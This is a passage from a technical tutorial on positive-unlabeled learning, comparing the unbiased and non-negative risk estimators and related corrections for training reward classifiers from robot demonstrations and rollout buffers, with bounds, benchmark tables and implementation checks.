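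PN learning can end in the same state. When Xu and Denil tracked GAIL's discriminator on the lifting task, it kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes, but its scores for held-out expert demonstrations fell as the policy trained. Its scores for held-out failures stayed near zero throughout. In both cases, the network recognizes the particular recordings it was trained on, but its scores are not useful for judging new successes.

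In PN learning with GAIL's logistic loss, the discriminator's possible gain from memorizing starts at zero and rises to a fixed limit as the policy improves. But with the unbiased estimator and the same loss, the possible gain is unlimited for any η above zero, so the classifier can collapse while the policy still fails almost every time.

The unbiased estimator also keeps favoring higher scores on the demonstrations for longer than the PN loss does. At a score of 5, an expert state's PN loss falls at a rate of only 0.0067 per unit increase in its score. The unbiased estimator falls at a rate of η per unit increase in the demonstrations' average score, however high the scores already are. At η = 0.4, that is about 60 times as fast. With the sigmoid loss, the rate does shrink at high scores.

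One advantage of the unbiased estimator is that its collapse is easy to see in the training log, because no classifier can have a true risk of −2.49. A PN loss near zero is harder to interpret because a discriminator that judges only the lift also reaches it early in training, when every rollout is a failure.

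## The non-negative correction

Since the true negative-class term cannot be below zero, Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimated term by zero whenever it is negative and leave it alone otherwise. Their non-negative estimator, nnPU, is

η · L_expert(+1) + max(0, L_rollout(−1) − η · L_expert(−1)).

For the classifier in the first worked example, the negative-class term is 0.09, so both estimators give a risk of 0.17. Once the network has memorized the demonstrations, the term is −0.376 and the unbiased estimate is −0.372. The non-negative estimator sets the term to zero, so its estimate is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004.

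### What the correction removes

The memorizing network's true risk is about 0.40, a hundred times the corrected estimate, so a corrected estimate near zero is not evidence of a good classifier. The correction only removes the gain from pushing the negative-class term further down during training.

This is easiest to see with the zero-one loss. Suppose η = 0.4 and exactly 40% of the buffer's states are successes. Any classifier that accepts all the demonstrations and at most 40% of the rollouts then has a corrected risk of zero, whichever rollouts it accepts.

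| Classifier | True risk | Unbiased | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts exactly the successes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the demonstrations and nothing else | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Accepts the demonstrations and a random 40% of other states | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the unbiased estimator, memorizing the demonstrations gives an estimated risk 0.4 lower than perfect classification. Under the non-negative estimator the two risks are equal, so the outcome of training depends on what the network has learned by the time the negative-class term reaches zero. If the network still gives similar scores to demonstrations and successful rollouts at that point, learning to tell them apart would barely reduce the estimated risk. Networks do seem to pass through such a stage, since in the digit experiment the network trained with the unbiased estimator also did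 well on test data early in training.

The remaining term, η · L_expert(+1), keeps rewarding higher scores on the demonstrations, but only weakly. With the logistic loss, η = 0.4 and demonstrations that score 5, the corrected estimate falls at a rate of only 0.0027 per unit increase in their average score once the negative-class term is below zero, about 150 times slower than the unbiased one. (The training procedure of Kiryo and colleagues goes further than the formula and can push the term back up.)

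Li, Dai and colleagues observe in *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the negative-class term approaches zero under nnPU. An engineer should therefore expect the log of a long training run to show a term near zero whether the classifier is good or bad, and held-out demonstrations remain the better check of its quality.

### Bias for a fixed classifier

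An engineer can use the estimator to evaluate a trained classifier on held-out demonstrations and rollouts, or to train a classifier by minimizing the estimated risk. The theory is much stronger for evaluation.

nnPU replaces the negative-class term with zero whenever that term is negative, so its risk estimate is at least as high as uPU's on every sample. Since uPU is unbiased, nnPU's bias is never negative, and it is zero only if the negative-class term has no chance of falling below zero.

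The bias equals the average amount by which the correction raises the estimate. This cannot exceed the largest possible raise times the probability that the correction acts at all. For a loss between 0 and 1, the largest raise is η, and the probability is at most the exponential bound on a negative term given earlier. Hence

0 ≤ bias ≤ η · exp(−2a² / (η²/n_p + 1/n_u)),

where a is again the true value of the negative-class term. Doubling both data sets doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential factor: a factor of 0.1 becomes 0.01, and then 0.0001 after another doubling.

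Kiryo and colleagues' version of this bound uses a lower limit on the average loss on failures instead of *a*. Their proof treats that average as the mean of the negative-class term, but the term's mean is 1 − η times that average. At η = 0.4, the printed exponent is therefore up to 2.8 times too large. The bias still shrinks exponentially, but more slowly than the printed formula implies.

The bias vanishes so fast that the corrected estimate approaches the true risk at the same rate as the unbiased one. Kiryo and colleagues call the corrected estimator "biased yet optimal" because the central limit theorem rules out a faster rate.

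### When the loss on failures is close to zero

The exponential bound assumes that the true loss on failures stays above some α greater than zero. This is reasonable for a mediocre classifier but false for a perfect one under the zero-one loss. If the images always reveal whether a lift is succeeding, the classes are separable and a perfect classifier exists. Its loss on failures is zero, so α = 0, the exponential factor is 1, and the bound stays at η however much data the laboratory collects.

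The actual bias is far smaller than that. A perfect classifier accepts every demonstration, so its negative-class term is the share of successes in the buffer minus η. With a million independent rollout states and η = 0.4, this difference has mean zero and standard deviation 0.0005. Setting its negative values to zero raises the mean to 0.0002, which is the bias. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the buffer's size rather than exponentially, but it is too small to matter.

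Consistency does not need the premise either. The true negative-class term is never below zero, so raising a negative estimate to zero always brings it closer to the true value. If the uncorrected term converges to its true value as the data grow, so does the corrected term. A near-perfect reward classifier therefore loses little besides the exponential guarantee.

The sigmoid loss is never exactly zero, so the premise holds in theory when scores are bounded. But a classifier that scores every failure at −10 has a loss on failures of 0.000045, and an exponent proportional to the square of that number is too small to be useful in practice.

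### Mean squared error

The correction always improves the negative-class term, but not always the estimated risk, which also contains the positive term. Errors in the two terms can offset each other, so removing only one error can make the total worse.

Kiryo and colleagues give four conditions under which the correction is certain to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true risk. The negative-class term must have some chance of being negative, the loss must be symmetric, and the true loss on failures must stay above some α greater than zero. The buffer must also be so much larger than the expert set that, when the correction acts, the rollout average is never more than 2α below its true value.

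With a large buffer, a negative-class term below zero is almost always caused by the demonstrations. Suppose a classifier has true average losses of 0.3 on successes labeled as successes, 0.7 on successes labeled as failures and 0.31 on rollouts labeled as failures, with η = 0.4. Its negative-class term is 0.31 − 0.28 = 0.03, and its true risk is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. If the recorded demonstrations happen to be unusually easy, with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the negative-class term becomes 0.31 − 0.32 = −0.01. The unbiased estimate is then 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07, and the non-negative estimate is 0.08.

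Both estimates are too low, and the corrected one is closer to 0.15. The symmetry of the loss guarantees this pattern, because when the demonstrations' loss as failures is too high, their loss as successes is too low by the same amount, which makes the positive term too low as well. Under the four conditions, the corrected estimate is still below the true risk by at least the amount of the correction, so a correction of c reduces the squared error by at least 3c².

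With a small buffer, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the same classifier is evaluated on hard demonstrations, with an average loss of 0.5 under either label, and on a handful of rollouts whose average loss is 0.18 instead of 0.31. The negative-class term is −0.02, the unbiased estimate is 0.18 and the corrected estimate is 0.20, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true risk of 0.15. This requires the rollout average to be off by 0.13, which is very unlikely with a million states from many episodes.

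No such guarantee holds for the logistic loss, which is not symmetric. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The perfect classifier above violates the condition on α, yet its mean squared error falls by about half because the correction replaces every negative estimate with the correct value.

### Error bounds for a trained classifier

For training, the theory has to cover every classifier in the model family at once. Kiryo and colleagues bound the estimation error of the classifier that minimizes the estimate. Let K_p and K_u be the family's Rademacher complexity on samples the size of the expert set and the buffer, and let λ be the steepest slope of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bounds are

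- uPU: 8ηλ · K_p + 4λ · K_u + S
- nnPU: 16ηλ · K_p + 8λ · K_u + S′ + 2η · exp(−2α² / (η²/n_p + 1/n_u)).

S and S′ are sampling terms that differ only slightly and shrink at the rate 2η/√n_p + 1/√n_u. For linear models with bounded weights, K_p and K_u shrink like 1/√n_p and 1/√n_u, so both bounds go to zero at the same rate if α is above zero. The nnPU bound also requires that flipping the sign of any classifier in the family gives another classifier in it.

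The unbiased estimator's complexity terms are half as large as nnPU's, but the formulas should not be read as a ranking of the two estimators. Kiryo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the proof techniques, not to the estimators. The unbiased estimator is a sum with one contribution from each example, so standard proof techniques apply directly. The maximum in nnPU prevents it from being separated this way, so its proof needs a different version of Rademacher complexity, which doubles the complexity terms.

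The premise about α is also stricter here, because the loss on failures must stay above α for every classifier in the family. Almost any useful family includes a classifier that labels everything a failure and so has practically no loss on failures. With sigmoid loss and scores limited to the range from −10 to 10, the exponential factor would remain close to 1 until the laboratory had hundreds of millions of independent demonstrations. Until then, the last term would add about 0.8 to the bound at η = 0.4. The bound can be repaired by removing α, because the corrected term is never further from the true value than the uncorrected one, for any classifier. A bound on the uncorrected term's largest error across the family therefore also covers the corrected term.

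No repair of this kind can make K_p small for a large network. If a network can match any pattern of plus and minus signs on the demonstrations with scores of +10 and −10, then K_p is 10. The sigmoid loss has a maximum slope of 1/4, so at η = 0.4 the first term of the bound alone is 8 for uPU and 16 for nnPU. The estimation error cannot exceed 1, so neither bound rules out any value it could take.

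Another reason this theory cannot explain any advantage of nnPU with neural networks is that it describes classifiers that minimize the estimate, and a network that has memorized the demonstrations comes as close to the lowest possible corrected risk as a perfect one does. Only experiments can show whether nnPU avoids memorization, and if it does, the reason must be how training proceeds.

### Four data sets and deep networks

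Kiryo and colleagues first looked at the digit perceptron described earlier. Its corrected training risk fell and then flattened. At the end of training, nnPU had a lower test risk than both uPU and PN learning.

They then trained deeper networks on four data sets, with 1,000 labeled positives each and the whole training set as unlabeled data.

| Data set | Positive class | Unlabeled examples | η | Labeled negatives for PN |
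|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even handwritten digits | 60,000 | 0.49 | 271 |
| epsilon | One of two given classes | 400,000 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 20News | Newsgroup posts from four of seven topic groups | 11,314 | 0.44 | 405 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of vehicles, against animals | 50,000 | 0.40 | about 560 |

The experiments used six-layer perceptrons for MNIST and epsilon, a five-layer network on averaged word vectors for 20News, and a 13-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. All runs used the sigmoid loss and a penalty on large weights, and each method ran on the same 10 random samplings of the data.

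The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four data sets despite the weight penalty, and the non-negative estimator fixed this on all four. It also beat PN learning on MNIST, epsilon and CIFAR-10, and matched it on 20News.

The comparison with uPU is fair because both estimators had the same data, networks and settings. The comparison with PN learning depends on how many negatives PN learning receives. Kiryo and colleagues used the theory of Niu and colleagues to set that number at a quarter of the level where the bounds for PN and PU learning would be equal given unlimited unlabeled data. On epsilon, for example, the break-even number is 1,000 and PN learning got 250. The result shows that 1,000 positives and a large unlabeled set can train a better classifier than 1,000 positives and a few hundred negatives. A laboratory that can label several thousand failures should not expect the same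 advantage from PU learning.

A robot's 50 demonstrations, with their many near-identical frames, are also easier to memorize than 1,000 separate photographs. And all these runs used the true class prior, which was between 0.40 and 0.50 and never changed. (In further runs with deliberately wrong priors, a slightly excessive one sometimes gave better results.)

### Accuracy when no negatives are available for model selection

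Training curves show whether a method overfits as training continues. Practitioners normally save the network at intervals and keep the best version, so an estimator that does well early and collapses later could still be useful. In PU learning they have to pick that version without labeled negatives, but many published comparisons use a fully labeled validation set to choose models.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares 17 PU methods and includes model selection by proxy accuracy, which needs only held-out positives and unlabeled examples. They trained each method's network for 20,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps. For each of three random splits of the data, they drew 10 random settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters, then kept the saved network with the best proxy accuracy. They used ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, for the photographs and a perceptron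 with one hidden layer for the letter data.

The benchmark removes its labeled positives from the unlabeled data, which lowers the class prior there and puts uPU and nnPU at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a calibrated version of each, which puts the labeled positives back into the unlabeled batches. The table gives test accuracy in percent after selection by proxy accuracy. ImageNette contains photographs in ten easily distinguished categories, and Letter contains measurements of printed letters. A and B are two ways of dividing the categories into positives and negatives.

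| Data set | uPU | nnPU | uPU, calibrated | nnPU, calibrated | Best of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 A | 80.2 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 B | 66.2 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| ImageNette A | 71.1 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| ImageNette B | 60.4 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Letter A | 75.0 | 85.1 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Letter B | 75.2 | 84.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

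Without calibration, nnPU is ahead of uPU in every row, by 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points. Calibration reduces the gap to an average of 0.5 points, with a range from 0.4 in favor of uPU to 1.9 in favor of nnPU. The largest remaining gap, on ImageNette B, is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of uPU's results across the three splits, which is 1.6 points.

Accuracy depends on the threshold a classifier uses to separate success from failure. When a classifier's scores serve directly as reward, ranking matters more. The benchmark measures ranking by AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The results follow the same pattern when networks are selected by a version of AUC computed from positive and unlabeled data. Without calibration, nnPU leads by 3 to 10 points. With calibration, the two methods are within about a point of each other, and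 each is ahead on three of the six tests.

The choice of selection criterion can reduce accuracy more than the choice of estimator. When Wang and colleagues selected uncalibrated networks by this ranking criterion and then measured accuracy, nnPU dropped from 69.8% to 56.0% on ImageNette B, below uPU's 66.4%. The selected nnPU networks accepted 99% of the positives, but only 53% of the images they accepted were positive. They ranked images well, but their threshold was in the wrong place. A laboratory that turns scores into a reward of 0 or 1 would have to reset the threshold before using such a network.

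Newer methods improve on both estimators only modestly. Calibrated nnPU is 0.4 to 2.3 points below the best method in each row, and ranks between second and ninth among the 17 when the other methods that need calibration also get it. Calibrated uPU ranks between first and eleventh. It has the highest accuracy on Letter A but is about four points below the best on both ImageNette tests. Dist-PU, which pushes the share of positive predictions toward the class prior, is the best method on CIFAR-10 A but is about five points behind calibrated nnPU on CIFAR-10 B. Wang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that some early, simple ones are already strong.

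Two features of the benchmark help the unbiased estimator and may explain why calibration nearly closes the gap. First, keeping the best saved network works as early stopping, so a collapse late in training does not hurt uPU's result. Detecting the collapse requires enough held-out positives, and the benchmark has hundreds or thousands of labeled positives per data set. Second, calibration reduces the benefit of memorization, because raising the scores of the labeled positives now also raises the average loss in the unlabeled term. If 30% of all positives carry labels, as the benchmark's settings suggest, and η is 0.5, a memorizing network can bring the negative-class term down to −0.35 under the zero-one loss, compared with −0.5 without calibration.

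Calibration would help the robot laboratory much less. Its 10,000 expert states would make up only 1% of the combined buffer, so at η = 0.4 memorization could still lower the term to −0.39. The near-tie between the estimators is therefore good evidence for settings with many labeled positives and careful model selection, but weaker evidence for a classifier trained on 50 demonstrations.

*PU-BENCH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an even larger comparison, with 18 methods, eight data sets and 2,880 evaluations. It is useful for studying robustness because it varies how many positives are labeled and how biased the choice of those positives is. However, as Wang and colleagues point out, it assumes a validation set with true labels, and a laboratory that had one could train on its labeled failures.

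## Training with the correction

The training algorithm that Kiryo and colleagues published with the non-negative formula is also meant to reverse memorization. Networks learn from mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, each used for one training step. When the negative-class term of a mini-batch is too low, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

### One mini-batch

At the start of each pass, the algorithm shuffles the expert set and the rollout buffer and divides both into the same number of mini-batches. For each one it does the following:

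1. Compute the negative-class term from this batch alone: T = L_rollout(−1) − η · L_expert(−1).
2. If T is at least −β, take an ordinary gradient step that lowers the unbiased risk, η · L_expert(+1) + T.
3. If T is below −β, take a step that lowers −T, and so raises T, with the step size multiplied by γ.

The tolerance β is zero or more, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The corrective step leaves out the positive term. Kiryo and colleagues report that γ hardly matters with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, and they used β = 0 and γ = 1 in all their experiments with deep networks.

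Applying automatic differentiation directly to the nnPU formula instead gives a different method. Suppose η = 0.4, the loss is the sigmoid loss, and every expert state in the batch scores +2 while every rollout state scores −2. Then T = 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.88 = −0.23. The table shows which way each rule pushes the scores, and how strongly per unit of score.

| Training rule | Expert scores | Rollout scores |
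|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | Up, 0.084 | Down, 0.105 |
| Derivative of the nnPU formula | Up, 0.042 | No push |
| Algorithm with β = 0, γ = 1 | Down, 0.042 | Up, 0.105 |

When T is negative, the maximum in the formula is constant and has no gradient, so only the positive term still affects training. That term raises the experts' scores, which increases L_expert(−1) and lowers T further. The algorithm instead pushes the two groups of scores back together.

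The algorithm therefore does not simply minimize the nnPU formula. A corrective step lowers the experts' scores, which increases the formula's value. Setting γ to zero would not make the algorithm follow the formula's derivative either, because it would skip the batch, whereas following the derivative would raise the experts' scores.

### The tolerance β

With a loss between 0 and 1, T is never lower than −η, so if β = η the correction never acts and the algorithm trains on the unbiased estimator. Kiryo and colleagues ran uPU this way in their digit experiment, with β = 1/2 and a class prior of about 1/2.

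The logistic loss has no upper limit, so no finite β restores the unbiased estimator unless the scores are bounded. If scores stay between −10 and 10, for example, β has to be about 10η. Without such a bound, β determines how far the network can separate experts from rollouts before the correction acts. At η = 0.4, a β of 0.4 switches the correction off under the sigmoid loss, but under the logistic loss the correction still acts once the experts score above about 1.35 and the rollouts below about −1.35. An engineer who changes the loss should therefore choose β again.

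Xu and Denil include the tolerance β in the estimator itself, as max(−β, T). They attribute this form to Kiryo and colleagues, but that estimator has 0 in place of −β. With a positive β, the estimate can again fall below zero.

### Small expert batches

The nnPU formula applies the maximum once, to the term computed from all the data, whereas the algorithm tests each batch separately. If two batches have terms of 0.10 and −0.06, the full-data term is 0.02 and the correction should not apply, but the second batch still triggers it. The batch maxima are 0.10 and 0, which average 0.05. In general, the average of the batch maxima is never below the maximum applied to the full-data term. Kiryo and colleagues present it as an upper bound that is easy to minimize in parallel.

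The gap comes from noise, and small expert batches are a major source. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of successes and about 8% of failures, and each loss is either 0 or 1. At η = 0.4, the average rollout loss is 0.37 and the true negative-class term is 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05. Suppose also that each batch contains enough rollouts to keep their average loss at 0.37.

| Expert states per batch | Batches with T below zero | Average of the batch maxima |
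|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.074 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.062 |
| 16 | 14% | 0.051 |
| 64 | 0.2% | 0.050 |

With four expert states per batch and β = 0, two in five training steps would lower the scores of demonstrations and raise those of rollouts, even though this classifier has not memorized anything.

Shuffling both data sets into the same number of batches makes this likely in robot experiments. With 10,000 expert states and a million rollout states, a batch with 400 rollout states has only four expert states. Xu and Denil avoid the problem by drawing a separate expert batch at every step, so they can choose its size freely. Larger expert batches reduce the noise between batches, but not the error from having only 50 demonstrations.

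A small tolerance β also helps. In the example, T never falls below −0.03, so β = 0.03 would prevent every false alarm and still catch a network that has memorized the demonstrations, for which T is close to −0.4. Tolerance matters most late in training, when the true value of T is often near zero. Roughly half of all batches can then fall below zero by chance, whatever the batch size, and the corrective step is no smaller when T is only slightly negative.

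### Checking an implementation

The correction works only if the loss is never negative. If the code uses a "loss" that is never positive, such as log D, the true negative-class term is never positive either, and even an excellent classifier triggers the correction. Most of the checks below test for this sign error or for swapped terms.

- The two logistic losses, −log D for a success and −log(1 − D) for a failure, should be non-negative for every state.
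- Before training, when all scores are near zero, T should be about 0.69 × (1 − η) for the logistic loss and 0.5 × (1 − η) for the sigmoid loss. A negative value means that a sign is wrong.
- Scores entered by hand, +5 for experts and −5 for rollouts, should give a clearly negative T, about −2.0 for the logistic loss at η = 0.4. If the code has exchanged experts and rollouts, T comes out at about +5.
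- The code should average experts and rollouts separately and multiply only the expert averages by η.
- The test applies to the batch's T, never to single examples. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) follows the same rule with several classes: it corrects the averaged risks and leaves the individual losses alone.
- If several processors share a batch, they should combine their averages before testing T. Otherwise each processor tests a smaller and noisier expert batch.
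- If someone has moved good rollouts from the buffer into the expert set, the weights change. With η the share of successes before the move and c the fraction of them moved, a formula from Wang and colleagues gives T = (1 − cη) · L_rollout(−1) − (1 − c)η · L_expert(−1). For η = 0.3 and c = 1/3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.2.
- The training log should record T and the unbiased risk. In a corrective step the optimizer minimizes −T, which is not an estimate of the risk.

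### Sign errors in two printed formulas

Both of the following errors arose where a paper rewrote the estimator with logarithms. In the 2019 version of their paper, Xu and Denil first give the general estimator correctly, apart from the tolerance, and then print this objective for imitation learning:

η · E_expert[log(1 − D)] + max(−β, E_expert[log D] − η · E_agent[log D]).

The printed formula swaps the weights inside the maximum, where the rollouts should have weight 1 and the experts weight η. It also uses log D, which is never positive. For an untrained discriminator with D = 0.5 everywhere and η = 0.5, the second argument of the maximum is −0.35, while the logistic loss gives +0.35. If D is 0.99 on experts and 0.01 on rollouts, the argument is 2.29, and minimizing it would lower D on the experts and raise it on the rollouts. The error probably comes from mixing label conventions, since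 Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels.

The version that Xu and Denil published at a robotics conference in 2020 asks for the maximization of

E_expert[log D] + min(β/η, (1/η) · E_agent[log(1 − D)] − E_expert[log(1 − D)]).

This is the correct objective divided by η with its sign reversed, so maximizing it is right. The pseudocode changed too. The 2019 version appears to print the corrective gradient in both branches, while the published version has the ordinary step in the first branch and the corrective step in the second, as in Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm with γ = 1.

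The code used in the experiments was probably right and the formula printed in 2019 wrong. Both versions report a discriminator that accepted held-out demonstrations and rejected held-out failures, and training on the 2019 formula would be unlikely to produce that result.

Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, train a classifier C to judge whether a robot can reach a given goal from its current state. The positives are goals that the robot did reach later in the same trajectory, and the unlabeled examples pair states with random goals. They print the loss as

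−[η · E_positive[log C] + max(E_unlabeled[log(1 − C)] − η · E_positive[log(1 − C)], 0)].

The first argument of the maximum is −T because the logarithms have no minus signs. With the minus sign in front of the bracket, the whole expression contributes −max(−T, 0), which equals T when T is negative and zero otherwise. The formula therefore drops a term of 0.09 and keeps a term of −0.376, which is the reverse of nnPU. Replacing the maximum with a minimum corrects it.

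When scores start near zero, T is positive, so the printed loss would only raise the scores of positives, and nothing would lower the scores of unreachable goals. Yang and Pajarinen's plot of the trained classifier shows scores falling from near 1 to near 0 as goals become harder to reach, so their code, too, probably differs from the printed loss. Their results provide little evidence about the correction in any case, because the classifier has almost no capacity to memorize. It is linear, and its only input is the robot's estimate of how many steps the goal will take.

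### Absolute-value correction

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, replace the maximum and the separate corrective step by an absolute value:

η · L_expert(+1) + |L_rollout(−1) − η · L_expert(−1)|.

When the negative-class term is below zero, an ordinary gradient step on this formula raises it, so the method needs no γ and no special training loop. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the corrected term is consistent. This simplifies training more for estimators that contain several subtractions. Under the max-based scheme, one of their estimators would require choosing among four candidate gradients at each update.

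The positive term now stays in the update. With the sigmoid loss, the two expert losses add up to 1, so the whole objective equals η − L_rollout(−1) while T is negative. Minimizing it raises the rollouts' scores and puts no gradient on the experts' scores. Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm would also lower the experts' scores.

The formula also makes memorization visible in the training log. For the memorizing network in the earlier example, it gives an estimated risk of 0.38, close to the true risk, whereas nnPU's estimate was almost zero.

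Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two corrections on 14 data sets, running 100 trials on each with settings tuned for nnPU. The absolute-value correction had lower average error on eight data sets, nnPU had lower error on four, and they tied on two. The two are about equally accurate in ordinary conditions, since no difference exceeded 0.5 percentage points and the standard deviations across trials were mostly between 1 and 2 points.

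The differences were larger when the labeled positives did not represent the positives in the test data. In one test, the labeled positives were the digits 1 and 3, and the test positives were 5 and 7. The error was 25.7% with the absolute value and 30.9% with nnPU. When the labeled newsgroup posts came from only two of the four positive topic groups, the absolute value did better by 1.8 to 3.1 points. Most of the other differences under such shifts were small, and some favored nnPU. These results are mildly encouraging for a robot that finds its own way of grasping, but a classifier with 26% error would still make a poor reward.

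### General correction functions

Both corrections belong to a family that keeps the negative-class term T when it is positive and replaces it with k · |T| when it is negative. The maximum, max(0, T), corresponds to k = 0, and the absolute value, |T|, to k = 1. A larger k penalizes a negative T more heavily.

The correction can also be applied to the whole estimated risk. *Learning from M-Tuple Dominant Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2025), which studies examples grouped into tuples, does this with both the maximum and the absolute value, after finding that test accuracy drops once the training loss turns negative. In PU learning, such a correction would take effect later than nnPU's. With η · L_expert(+1) = 0.08 and T = −0.05, the total is still 0.03, so only nnPU's correction acts. Once the total is negative, the maximum gives no gradient for any part of the risk, so the network learns nothing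 from that batch.

Similar corrections are also used outside PU learning. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) apply them to overfitting in two other settings, where each label gives a class the example does not belong to and where annotators compare pairs of examples.

### Matching a fixed level

A proposal from November 2025 abandons the subtraction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, start from the losses a perfect classifier would have on each data set and penalize the distance from them. For a data set s with a share η_s of positives and a symmetric loss whose two values add up to 1, the penalty is

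|L_s(+1) − (1 − η_s)| + |L_s(−1) − η_s|.

The objective sums these penalties, weighting each by its set's share of the data. For the sigmoid loss, setting η_s = 1 for the expert set and η_s = η for the buffer reduces the penalties to 2 · L_expert(+1) and 2 · |L_rollout(−1) − η|. This trains the classifier to accept the demonstrations and a share η of the rollouts, much as in Dist-PU.

Zhang and colleagues claim more stable training, and an error in η only shifts a fixed target. However, the absolute value has a corner at that target, so the formula is not smooth there. The formula also requires a symmetric loss, which rules out GAIL's logistic loss, and it assumes that a perfect classifier exists. If some images do not show whether the lift succeeded, the best classifier may accept a share of rollouts other than η, and the objective penalizes it even with unlimited data. As with nnPU, a network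 can still reach zero by accepting the wrong rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with both earlier corrections on five image data sets, each with 20,000 examples and a class prior of 0.1. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Data set | nnPU | Absolute value | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.8 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.5 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
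| CIFAR-10 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| SVHN | 87.0 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| KMNIST | 87.2 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

The new method beats nnPU on four of the five datasets. The clearest gain is on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, where the 2.4-point lead is about three times the standard deviation of nnPU's runs. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the lead is 4 points, but nnPU's results vary by about as much. The absolute value's results on SVHN have a standard deviation of 13.8 points, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong. Five runs at a single, low class prior are weak evidence for a reward classifier, because the share of successes in its buffer rises as the policy improves.

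## Small expert sets and large rollout buffers

Information about what a success looks like comes from the demonstrations, and correcting the risk formula adds none. Each new demonstration takes an operator's time, while the robot can double its rollout buffer overnight.

### Which data limit accuracy

According to Kiryo and colleagues, the error in the negative-class term for a fixed classifier shrinks at the rate η/√n_p + 1/√n_u. The table shows the expert and rollout parts separately for η = 0.5, assuming all examples are independent.

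| Data | Expert part | Rollout part |
|---|---|---|
| 50 demonstrations, 1,000,000 rollout states | 0.071 | 0.001 |
| Ten times as many rollout states | 0.071 | 0.0003 |
| A hundredth of the rollout states | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| Four times as many demonstrations | 0.035 | 0.001 |

Making the rollout buffer ten times larger changes almost nothing. Discarding 99% of it does some harm, but about 15 extra demonstrations would offset that. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and are too rough to serve as error bars. For a loss between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the expert part is at most half the figure in the table.

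The expert part is also proportional to η, so the shortage of demonstrations matters more as the policy improves. With 50 demonstrations, the expert part rises from 0.014 when successes make up 10% of the buffer to 0.127 when they make up 90%.

If a laboratory has labeled some failures, PU learning may not be the best use of a large buffer. With 50 demonstrations and η = 0.6, PN learning has the tighter error bound once there are more than 22 labeled failures, regardless of the number of rollouts. Niu and colleagues also analyze the mirror image of PU learning, which trains on labeled failures and unlabeled data and estimates the loss on successes by subtraction. In the same example with 50 labeled failures and unlimited rollouts, its bound is 0.113 up to a shared factor, compared with 0.141 for PN learning and 0.170 for PU learning. Unless the PU and PN bounds are exactly equal, either PU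 learning or its mirror image has a tighter bound than PN learning once the buffer is large enough.

### How many independent examples 50 demonstrations contain

The 10,000 frames from the 50 demonstrations amount to far fewer independent examples, because a classifier that misjudges one frame probably misjudges the neighbouring frames too.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated examples into an equivalent number of independent ones. For N demonstrations of k frames each, it gives

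n_eff = N·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the classifier's losses on two frames of the same demonstration.

| ρ | 200 frames each (10,000 states) | 400 frames each (20,000 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 478 | 489 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 56 |

Recording at twice the frame rate doubles the number of states but adds almost no information. n_eff cannot exceed N/ρ, however long the demonstrations are. An engineer who treated 20,000 frames as independent would estimate the expert part of the error at 0.0035, one-twentieth of the value for 50 independent examples.

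The correlation ρ depends on the classifier, so no single value applies throughout a project. A simple alternative is to average the loss within each demonstration and estimate the error from the spread of those 50 averages.

States within a rollout are also correlated. A million states in episodes of 200 steps make up 5,000 episodes, and if each episode counts as one example, the rollout part of the error rises from 0.001 to 0.014. This is still a fifth of the expert part at η = 0.5. Early in training, if only 1% of the buffer consists of successes, the expert part is 0.0014, a tenth of the rollout part. More rollouts help at that stage, because an error of 0.014 is larger than the 0.01 risk of a classifier that labels everything a failure.

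### The chance of a negative term for a fixed classifier

With so few demonstrations, the negative-class term can fall below zero by chance alone. The exponential bound on this probability, used earlier without proof, follows from McDiarmid's (bounded-difference) inequality. If a quantity is computed from independent draws, and replacing draw i changes it by at most c_i, then the probability that it falls at least t below its mean is at most exp(−2t² / Σc_i²).

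For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one expert example changes the negative-class term by at most η/n_p. There are n_p such examples, so together they contribute n_p · (η/n_p)² = η²/n_p to the sum. The rollouts contribute 1/n_u in the same way. If the term's true value is a, an estimate below zero has fallen more than a below its mean. Setting t = a gives

P(negative-class term < 0) ≤ exp(−2a² / (η²/n_p + 1/n_u)).

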